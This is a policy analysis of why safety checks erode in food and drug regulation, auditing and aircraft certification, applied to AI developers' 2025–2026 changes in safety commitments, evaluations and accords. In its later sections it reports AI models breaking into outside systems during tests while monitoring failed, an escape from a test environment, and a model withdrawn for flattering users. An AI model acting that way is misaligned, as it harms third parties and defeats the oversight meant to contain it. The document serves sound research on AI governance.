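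The 2011 law called for codes on batches of produce so that investigators could trace contamination quickly. The rule requiring them was due to take effect in January 2026, but the FDA delayed it again under pressure from companies that objected.

### Drug factories and the influence of fees

Inspections of drug factories have also fallen, to 1,065 in fiscal 2023, 36% fewer than in 2019, according to the GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). The FDA carried out about 40 inspections for every 100 factories on its list in 2019 and about 22 in 2023. If these were random audits, the penalty needed to deter cheating would rise from 1.5 to about 3.5 times the gain from it. But the FDA chooses most factories for routine inspection by risk, so the most dangerous ones are more likely to be inspected than the average suggests.

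The FDA struggled to keep its drug investigators. Between October 2021 and June 2024, it hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 and lost 105. Most of those who left, 61%, moved to other jobs within the FDA. The agency blamed pay, training, workload, the strain on family life, and the frequency and conditions of travel. It had plans to improve pay and training, but not to reduce travel or workload, because it could then carry out fewer inspections. In June 2024, seven of its nine investigator posts in China were vacant, as were four of seven in India.

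With so few investigators, improving inspections can reduce the number carried out. The FDA has been testing unannounced inspections in India and China, where factories have usually had advance notice. It decided to send two investigators to each one for safety, although most inspections had needed only one. For low-risk drug factories, it instead planned shorter visits in 2024, which left more time for risky ones. It is also piloting one-day food inspections. Michael Rogers, who spent nearly 35 years in inspection roles at the agency, told Perrone that these aren't equivalent to traditional inspections, which can take a week or more to document serious problems.

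Company fees rose from 23% of the FDA's funding in 2008 to 48% in 2024, but the share varies widely between its fields of work.

| Field | Share of 2023 funding from fees | Staff in 2008 | Staff in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drugs | 66% | 2,996 | 7,542 |
| Medical devices | 40% | 1,570 | 2,540 |
| Food and cosmetics | Almost none | 2,614 | 4,024 |
| Tobacco | 100% | 0 | 1,311 |

Fees have helped the drug programme grow fastest, but more staff do not always lead to more inspections. The food programme grew by half over the same period, but its foreign inspections fell after 2019. Tobacco companies pay for all of the FDA's tobacco work, yet the agency struggled to hire enough people to review their applications. In October 2022, more than 50,000 tobacco products remained on the market while their makers waited for a decision.

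Fees also influence which checks come first. Government Executive's *FDA clinical inspections are plummeting due to staffing issues* (2024) reports that the FDA was increasingly forgoing random inspections of clinical research and investigations of reported problems. It prioritized inspections for pending drug applications, and agency officials said this prevented delays for the companies that paid fees. Random inspections mostly benefit patients, who, unlike companies waiting for an application inspection, don't know when one is due.

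A pooled fund for AI evaluation could develop the same bias. Even if developers had no say in who tested their models, they would press the fund to finish the tests that held up their launches, and the fund might postpone surprise checks after release. It would need a separate budget for work that no developer wants done.

The FDA also lets private organisations review some medical devices in its place. In September 2026, the GAO's *Medical Devices* urged the agency to strengthen its policies for auditing these reviewers. A regulator saves work by delegating checks only if supervising the checkers takes less effort than doing the checks itself.

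### Drug reviews that finish just before a deadline

Drug companies began paying for reviews under a 1992 law, and in return the FDA promised faster decisions. Congress shortened the standard deadline to 10 months in 1997 and kept a six-month deadline for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The agency aims to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Faster reviews helped patients as well as companies, since a slow review also delays a good drug.

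Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, asked whether the deadlines had made decisions worse. They used approval times for new drugs from 1950 to 2004 to compare approvals before and after the law. After the law, approvals began to bunch just before the deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning, compared with drugs approved at other times.

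Withdrawals are rare, so these estimates are imprecise. The plausible range for the first estimate ran from 1.3 to 27.8. Reviewers may also take longest on drugs that are hard to judge, and those drugs might have caused more problems regardless of the deadline.

The FDA rejected the finding. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. FDA staff later wrote to the journal that the study's data contained errors and that the agency's own data showed no statistically significant differences. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data but stood by their main conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and other co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The link between deadlines and safety problems is plausible and has some support, but its size is uncertain.

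According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and colleagues recommended relying more on staffing and less on deadlines, which they thought would keep reviews fast without the added risk. The FDA has since allowed somewhat more time for drugs with a new active ingredient by starting the 10-month clock for a standard review after a 60-day filing period, for a total of up to a year.

The FDA has no competitors, but its review deadlines expose it to some of the commercial pressure that drug companies face. Companies lose sales with each day of delay, and they negotiate the deadlines as part of the agreement on fees. Reviewers then have to finish on time. An AI evaluator working to a fixed launch date would be in much the same position, even if a donor paid its salaries.

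### Audit steps that accountants sign off but don't do

In accounting, the company under audit pays the auditor, and audit firms compete for its business partly on price. The winning firm divides its fee into hours and gives each step of the audit a time budget. A junior accountant who can't finish a step in time can ask for more hours, work unpaid, or sign off the step unfinished. Asking for more hours may look like incompetence. Working unpaid hides the shortage of time, so next year's budget is likely to be just as tight.

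In a survey for the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, which the American accounting profession set up in the 1970s to examine its own work, more than half of respondents admitted that they had at some time signed off a required audit step without completing it or noting the omission. Time pressure was a leading reason. Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor Time Budget Pressure*, studied senior staff at three large firms in Ireland and found that such behaviour was more common when people thought their time budgets were harder to meet.

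These surveys are old, and because they rely on people to report their own misconduct, the true rates could be higher. The practice has not disappeared. In 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the audit firm BF Borgers of copying documents from earlier audits, changing the dates and presenting them as new work. The case affected more than 1,500 company filings. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and accepted a permanent ban from auditing listed companies.

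The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, rechecks a sample of audits. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee. As in the pollution experiment in Gujarat, neither the auditor nor its client chooses who does the rechecking. The PCAOB considers a deficiency serious when the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

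| Audits with a serious deficiency | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 46% | 39% |
| Four largest US firms | 26% | 20% |

The PCAOB selects many audits because they look risky, so these percentages don't apply to audits in general. A deficient audit can also reach the right conclusion, and the rates don't separate steps that staff skipped from those they did badly. But even though the largest firms are inspected every year, a fifth of their audits examined in 2024 had serious deficiencies. The lower rate at large firms fits Linda DeAngelo's argument that an auditor with more clients has more to lose, though large firms also have more money for training and supervision.

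### Evidence that inspections reduce harm

The benefits of inspections are hard to measure because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble. Inspected factories may therefore have more accidents than others even if every visit makes them safer.

California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some high-hazard workplaces for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more in the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26% more. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

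Each inspection saved an estimated $355,000 in medical costs and lost pay. By comparison, an FDA inspection of a high-risk food facility costs about $28,600. The two agencies do different work, so the comparison doesn't measure what food inspections achieve, but it shows that a routine inspection can save far more than such inspections typically cost.

Better targeting could increase the benefit of inspections without more inspectors. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a national programme that also chose some workplaces at random, and found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years. It then used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries, and estimated that sending the same number of inspectors to those workplaces would have prevented more than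 twice as many.

### Telling the causes apart

The cases point to four causes of weak checking, each with its own signs and remedies.

| Cause | Clearest case | Sign to look for | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Certification of the 737 MAX | A company weakens checks after a rival moves ahead | A rule that binds every competitor |
| Deadlines and time budgets | Drug reviews and financial audits | Work bunches just before the deadline, or recorded hours match the budget too neatly | More staff, or permission to finish late |
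| Staffing | FDA inspections of food and drug factories | Checks fall at good and bad companies alike, and vacancies rise | Better pay and conditions, and earlier training |
| Poor targeting or triggers | Visits to closed food facilities; the door plug | Many checks achieve nothing, while serious problems get none | Better records, and checks that don't rely on a report from the people under inspection |

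These causes often combine. Competition for clients keeps audit fees low, which tightens time budgets and leads junior staff to skip steps. A firm that saw only the skipped steps might blame dishonest employees and replace them, but the new staff would face the same pressure.

The most precise figures provide the weakest evidence that competition reduces checking. The FDA's records show thousands of missed inspections, but a staffing shortage explains most of them. For the 737 MAX, the committee had emails, contracts and a survey that showed commercial pressure, but it studied only one aircraft and couldn't observe what Boeing would have done without a rival. None of these cases shows how much less checking an industry does when competition increases. The comparison of New York garages comes closer, since those with more competitors nearby passed more cars.

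Misjudging why AI developers cut tests can waste money. If they cut tests to stay ahead of each other, paying for more evaluators will not stop them. If they cut tests because too few people know how to run them, a law requiring more tests could create a legal duty that nobody can carry out, like the FDA's target of 19,200 foreign inspections.

### What carries over to AI

AI evaluation faces much the same shortage of inspectors. Evaluators need scarce skills, and METR's founder has described how rising pay at AI companies makes hiring harder. The FDA's experience suggests that new funding will take years to have its full effect, because new staff need training and experienced staff keep leaving. Accenture's and Anthropic's planned $2 billion could worsen the shortage at first if it draws specialists away from smaller evaluators.

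Employees who check their own company's models face a conflict like that of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, work for the company whose launches they assess. As a cheap safeguard based on the Boeing survey, a developer could regularly ask its safety staff, anonymously, whether they feel pressured and whether they would fear reporting it, then let an outside body publish the results.

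The door plug case also applies directly to AI. Many AI safety policies require a new evaluation only when a model is substantially more capable than the last one, and the developer usually decides whether it is. If staff wrongly class a model as a minor update, nobody starts the evaluation. The 737 MAX had a related problem, since each derivative could rely partly on approvals for earlier ones. A series of modest updates can similarly produce a very different AI model without any one update requiring a full evaluation.

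Other features of these industries don't carry over to AI, such as the number of sites to inspect. The FDA has to cover about 200,000 food facilities at home and abroad, while only a few companies build frontier models. If ten developers each had a major release every 110 days, there would be about 33 releases a year. Auditing all of them at the $5 million each assumed in the earlier examples would cost about $165 million, less than a quarter of the cost of meeting the FDA's foreign food inspection target. With so few developers, evaluators don't need to limit audits to a sample of releases, though they may have to if they lack people, time or access.

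Food and drug factories also change slowly enough for an inspection every few years to be useful, but a frontier developer may release several new models in a year. The California results may not apply either, because those inspectors could look for known hazards such as an unguarded machine, while AI evaluators are still working out what to look for and how to measure it.

AI differs most from these industries in how failures are investigated. The NTSB can demand records and interview witnesses without the company's consent, and it doesn't depend on the company for future access. When METR and Redwood Research examined the incident at OpenAI, they relied on the access OpenAI gave them. An AI developer could therefore have a failure like the missing bolts without outsiders ever learning which check had failed.

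## Which steps AI developers have shortened, dropped or restored

AI developers have dropped some checks since the start of 2025 and added others. They publish changes to their safety policies, often with reasons, but rarely publish how long anyone spent testing a particular model. The evidence is therefore stronger on changes in what developers promise than on how long they test.

The grades in the table rate only the evidence that each change happened, not the evidence for its cause. "Strong" means the company itself described or admitted the change. "Moderate" means outsiders identified it from named documents or events. "Weak" means the report of the change names no model and gives no figures.

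| Date | Change | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops a promise to define tests for the next risk level in advance | Dropped | Strong |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Narrowed | Strong |
| May 2025 | Anthropic turns on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Added | Strong |
| 2025 | Developers give outside evaluators very little time | Shortened | Weak |
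| February 2026 | Anthropic gives up its general pledge to pause, and promises regular risk reports | Dropped and added | Strong |
| By June 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weaken their pause pledges | Weakened | Moderate |
| By June 2026 | OpenAI completes outside tests only after broad internal use | Postponed | Strong |
| June and July 2026 | The US government holds up models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Added | Moderate |
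| By July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic test powerful models without the usual safeguards | Omitted | Strong |
| By September 2026 | Both companies pause training after incidents | Added | Moderate |

### Small changes to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the third major version of the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The first, from September 2023, relied on if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't get the safeguards ready before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

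Anthropic loosened parts of the policy well before 2026. In October 2024 it doubled the interval between full assessments, from three to six months' worth of improvements made after training. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before its models reached that level, because capabilities turned out not to fall into neat levels. Anthropic's reasons for both changes concerned testing methods, and it did not mention a competitor in either case.

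In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard must protect against. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that criminals were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal it. That same month, it put ASL-3 safeguards into use for the first time. Anthropic may have relaxed the requirement because it would soon have to meet it, or it may have learned which parts of the standard mattered while preparing to meet it. The published reasons fit both explanations.

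### The February 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced most of the policy. The table compares the main provisions, based on the policy and Williams and Freund's analysis.

| Provision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready in time | Pause, with an exception if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safety measures |
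| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by state-backed attackers | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI can do an entry-level researcher's work | A written case that risks are acceptable | No separate case |
| Regular reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some internal models |

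The clearest example of a dropped check is the written safety argument for AI that can do research, although the pause has attracted the most attention. Anthropic now sets its threshold for automated research much higher, at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Even at that threshold, it recommends that the industry produce a strong safety argument but does not commit to producing one itself. Williams and Freund note that the new risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

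Anthropic's main stated reason is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen. It was preparing for a race in which it might fall behind, and named no rival that had already forced it to skip a check.

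In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) added reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported had ambiguous results. Anthropic also thought that one company might be unable to provide some later safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

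Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it could have to adopt very costly safeguards or pause, so it had a reason not to declare it. The same incentive appears in models of costly state verification, where reports of safety need an audit if admitting danger is expensive. Anthropic instead reduced the consequences of admitting danger. That may produce more honest reports, but a report of high risk no longer has to stop a release.

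Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite negatively but came to view it more positively. They prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit pledge would have drawn public scrutiny. In the skipping condition, where a developer compares the cost of a check with what it saves, losing the pledge lowers the penalty for skipping.

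They also point out that Anthropic could have made more commitments with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability. Competition explains avoiding an open-ended pause much better than it explains omitting these commitments. Anthropic also has to arrange outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that could greatly accelerate research and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. None of its models met that test in February.

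The remaining promises to delay closely match the earlier example of two developers, in which a developer loses much less by delaying if its rival also stops. Anthropic promises to delay when no rival is close or when all close rivals have strong safeguards, the two situations in which it would lose least by waiting. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts at comparable cost, but not necessarily to delay a model to do so.

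These clauses could help keep a high standard in place once every developer has reached it, but they do less to get developers to that standard. If every company waited for strong evidence that all the others were being careful, none would have to move first.

Anthropic published three more versions of its policy by the end of May and version 3.4 on 8 July. An auditor comparing the company's conduct with its policy therefore has to establish which of six versions, including the one in force until February, applied on a given day in 2026.

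### The July 2026 study

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine AI companies on safety. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, gathered public documents and news reports up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Five replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas using 37 indicators, weighting each as they saw fit. Anthropic had the highest average, 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

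The study found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached specified dangers. According to its reviewers, OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, and Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The reviewers give less detail about Meta. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board".

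Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several members of its panel share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify. Both points affect the grades more than the finding about pledges, which readers can check by comparing old and new policies.

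The institute also couldn't verify what companies told it, and it had little evidence about practices they keep private. It added two indicators, on military work and serious incidents, so a company's overall grade could fall from one edition to the next without any change in its testing.

A company that abandons a pledge to pause may still run every test it ran before. The change matters only when a test result is bad, because the company is then freer to continue. According to the study, developers have also made additions. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use, and Meta published more detail on how it identifies risks.

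### How long evaluators get, and when they start

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from 2025 and 2026 that developers limited evaluators' access and demanded very short turnaround times. The claim is plausible but hard to use, because the paper does not name the models or give the number of days. Showing that evaluators lost time would also require knowing how much time they had before, or how much the work requires.

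The Future of Life Institute's survey gives a rare figure for how long outside evaluators have access before release. OpenAI and one other company said the longest continuous access any evaluator had was "more than two weeks". The next option was more than three weeks, so the longest access at each company lasted between two and three weeks. That is at or below the bottom of the range of a few weeks to a few months that Brundage and colleagues suggest for a limited audit. The survey answers don't show whether access has become shorter, and other evaluators may have had much less time.

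OpenAI also told the institute that outsiders had finished their safety tests only after broad internal use of the model had begun. The study describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose this timing, although its appendix records another company's answer that outside tests came first. OpenAI's answer is strong evidence that the tests finished late, since the company had little to gain by admitting it.

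Competition could explain the late tests even though internal use brings in no sales. Developers use their newest models to build the next ones, so keeping a model from staff until outsiders have tested it would slow research. The tests may also come late for a practical reason, since employees try out unfinished versions while evaluators usually want something close to the final model. A developer could let a small team use the model during outside testing and give it to the rest of the staff afterwards.

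Developers skip some steps for specific technical reasons. In one demanding test, they train a model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task to find out the worst a skilled attacker could achieve with it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, but not for GPT-5.5. It told the institute that testing a version without safeguards was enough for a model whose weights it does not release. OpenAI's view of who could misuse the model explains this omission better than a race between developers does, although anyone who stole the weights could retrain GPT-5.5 too.

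Google DeepMind disclosed that it made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests. The changes may well have been harmless, but the model's published summary didn't mention them, so its readers couldn't have known that the tested and released versions differed.

The institute also found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models it examined. One reason may be that such trials are slow. Anthropic's studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. If major releases are about 110 days apart, as Gomez and colleagues estimated, a six-month trial will always produce results for an outdated model. Fast competition can make a slow check less useful even if no manager decides to cut it, and a developer can then argue, with some justification, that the check would not have changed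 its decision.

### Tests without the usual safeguards

OpenAI's safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, according to Gioino (2026) in *'We can't trust them completely'*. OpenAI's report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the models were doing. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during testing, while running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions.

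Testers have a good reason to switch off a model's own safeguards, but no good reason to leave the test unwatched. The missing layers were therefore containment and monitoring, which the developers needed more than usual because the safeguards were off.

Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing. He said too little adversarial testing was "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents, but didn't point to a specific case. He also suspected that the evaluations published before a release didn't represent how staff had used the model.

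Nothing in these accounts links the missing safeguards to a rival's launch. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute, in a survey response earlier in the year, that strong hacking abilities made internal use a risk in its own right and that it was speeding up work on safeguards. So it had recognised the danger before July but hadn't finished responding to it. The delay could have come from pressure to keep developing, a shortage of engineers, or a belief that a closed test environment was safe enough. An outside review in 2026 found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI then widened the monitoring.

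### Paused training and delayed releases

Both companies paused training runs after the incidents and asked METR for an outside review. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a result of an open letter. The letter, which both companies endorsed, asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if needed. A commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI welcomed the pauses but wanted the next one to come "proactively", before a loss of control. Gioino reports that later in September OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training for the second time in three months.

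These pauses contradict the simplest version of the argument about competition, in which a developer in a race never stops, but they fit the skipping condition. After a serious incident, a developer learns that its models are more dangerous than it thought and that it may bear more of the harm itself, so checks it had neglected become worth doing. Each leading developer also had less to lose by waiting because the other stopped at around the same time. Without knowing how long each pause lasted and how large the training runs were, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies gave up much.

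Governments caused other delays. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess its abilities, before releasing it to everyone on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). These interventions added to the checking of AI models, but they are little evidence of what the companies would have done on their own.

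Developers have also added checks voluntarily. Anthropic built filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons to meet its own ASL-3 standard, and later judged the cost reasonable. It kept those safeguards through the 2026 rewrite. OpenAI added tests of how its models respond over long conversations about mental health and self-harm, after finding that its older tests had become too easy. In 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering, and restored a safer version, but the public had already used the worse one.

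### How well competition explains the record

AI developers face a lot of commercial pressure to stay ahead of rivals, because investors will want a return. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations. It also cited a forecast that companies would spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Some people told Mills that it was possible to work out how to expand AI safely, and others said lawsuits gave companies a reason to be careful.

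But this pressure applies to every check, so by itself it can't explain why Anthropic dropped one commitment and kept another. The skipping condition explains this better, because it predicts that developers will be more willing to drop checks that could delay a model for a long time than checks that run alongside other work. Anthropic's rewrite fits that prediction, since it replaced an open-ended pause with regular reports that need not delay a release.

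Pressure to launch explains the monitoring failures less well, because watching an internal test takes staff and computing power but doesn't have to delay a launch. A developer that left out such a check probably hadn't finished building the monitoring system or underestimated the risk, as Boeing's managers probably did with the 737 MAX.

The weaker pause pledges look like the cluster of cuts that the condition predicts when developers stop trusting one another to keep a check. Williams and Freund warned in the spring that other companies might use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse. But the study doesn't date the other three companies' changes, so they may have come before Anthropic's. Many developers had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they could have independently discovered the same flaws, such as thresholds too vague to test against.

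On present evidence, competition is an admitted cause of the change to Anthropic's pause pledge, a likely cause of similar changes elsewhere, and a possible cause of late outside testing and short evaluation windows. The technical reasons the companies gave for Anthropic's earlier changes and OpenAI's choice of tests for GPT-5.5 are at least as convincing as competition.

### Data for a proper test

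To measure the effect of competition, researchers would need the same basic facts about every major release:

- the dates when each internal and outside test began and ended, and the hours that people worked on it
- the access each evaluator had, and the version of the model it tested
- the dates when employees and then the public first used the model
- the number of qualified staff available, and any change in testing methods
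- the dates when rivals announced and released their models

The Future of Life Institute could collect some of this information by asking developers for the start and end dates of every outside evaluation, not just the longest one. Evaluators could also publish their own dates so that readers could check the developers' answers.

Researchers could then compare launches that came soon after a rival's release with other launches. If competition causes the cuts, they should mainly affect checks that delay the release. If checks that run alongside other work shrink as well, a staff shortage is a better explanation. If testers have become faster, they should find as many planted flaws as before in fewer days.

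While government action kept Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic's rivals had less reason to fear losing customers to it. If they had used those weeks for longer tests, that would have been evidence that competition normally shortens testing. But the government soon intervened with GPT-5.6 too, which makes it hard to separate the effects of weaker competition from those of the intervention.

Even complete data would take time to accumulate. Suppose that testing time typically varies by ten days between releases for unrelated reasons, and that competition cuts it by five days. Researchers would need about 126 releases, half of them under competitive pressure, to have an 80% chance of detecting the cut by the usual statistical standard. At 33 major releases a year across ten developers, that would take almost four years. Detecting a ten-day cut would take about 32 releases, or roughly one year.

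## Voluntary commitments to keep the layers in place

A developer can promise to keep a check that it may later want to skip. The promise works by raising the expected penalty in the skipping condition. In the original example, the developer gained $8 million by skipping layer B, so a promise to run B is believable only if breaking it would cost the developer more than $8 million on average.

### Three tests of a believable promise

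A believable promise has a specific trigger, so that people can agree on when the developer should have acted. Outsiders must also be able to detect a breach, and the developer must lose something by it, such as customers, staff or money.

A voluntary commitment can fail to deter a breach if any one part of it is weak. Let t be the chance that the trigger is clear enough to settle whether a breach occurred, v the chance that outsiders see the breach, and L what the developer then loses. The expected penalty is t × v × L. If t and v are both 50%, L must exceed $32 million to outweigh an $8 million gain from the breach. If vague wording cuts t to 10%, L must exceed $160 million.

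Anthropic's promise to publish a risk report every three to six months does well on the first two tests, because outsiders can easily tell when a report is missing. Its promise to delay a model when it has a clear lead does worse. Developers keep their best models private for a time, so outsiders often can't tell who is ahead.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some safety policies let a developer relax a safeguard if a rival doesn't match it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows this after another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

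The case for such clauses is reasonable. Suppose a safeguard would prevent 100 attacks if every developer used it. If one developer drops it and 70 of the attackers switch to that developer's model, the safeguard prevents only 30 attacks at the other companies but costs them as much as before. Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. A matching clause may also discourage rivals from dropping a safeguard, since they can't expect to keep the advantage for long.

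This reasoning applies best to misuse, where a criminal can choose the least protected model. It doesn't apply to a developer's control over its own AI agents. If those agents break into a hospital's computers, the harm is just as great whether or not a rival monitors its own agents carefully. A clause that lets a developer weaken internal monitoring because a competitor has done so is therefore hard to justify.

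Such clauses also tend to let the least careful company set the standard. The developer that wants to relax a safeguard is usually the one that decides whether its rivals have kept theirs. If four rivals all keep a safeguard, but the developer has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that any given rival has dropped it, there is about a 19% chance that it will believe at least one has. If rivals have similar clauses, one mistake could lead them all to drop the safeguard.

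A narrower clause would avoid much of this. It could require an outside evaluator to confirm what the rival had done, limit the change to the safeguard in question, and make the developer restore that safeguard once the rival restored its own.

### The pledges of September 2026

The leaders of the largest American AI developers all endorsed a slower pace on 12 September 2026, after an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

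"Pacing" here doesn't mean that training stops. It means that developers take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They verify its safety practices, report incidents and assess the training process as well as finished models.
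2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which it could take alone. Amodei also accepted a limit for whole countries that resembles a rival-dependent clause. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the essay warned democracies against slowing down by more than their lead over authoritarian states.

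Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, publicly agreed about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed by lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that evening. Berkowitz pointed out that the companies still had to agree on what "slow" meant. Without a speed or a date, nobody could show that a company had broken its commitment. Altman's separate pledge to give outside evaluators employee-level access was easier to check.

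Critics doubted the motives behind the pledges. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposals would look like an attempt at regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A leader may gain from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. But a promise can hold whatever its motive if outsiders can see a breach and the developer would lose a lot by breaking it.

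Amodei argues that competition for staff makes a good reputation valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After hearing this from a few people, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and the threat of disappointing recruits didn't stop Anthropic and others from weakening their pause pledges. This pressure is probably better at preserving visible practices that require little sacrifice than at preserving promises to give up a launch.

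### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text, under which each company must set up four layers:

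1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and use, in areas including cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They also have to ensure that models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
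4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that turning the four steps into law might eventually make sense. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

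The fourth layer could matter more than it seems to, because a committee that hears directly from safety staff gives them a way around executives who don't want to listen. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

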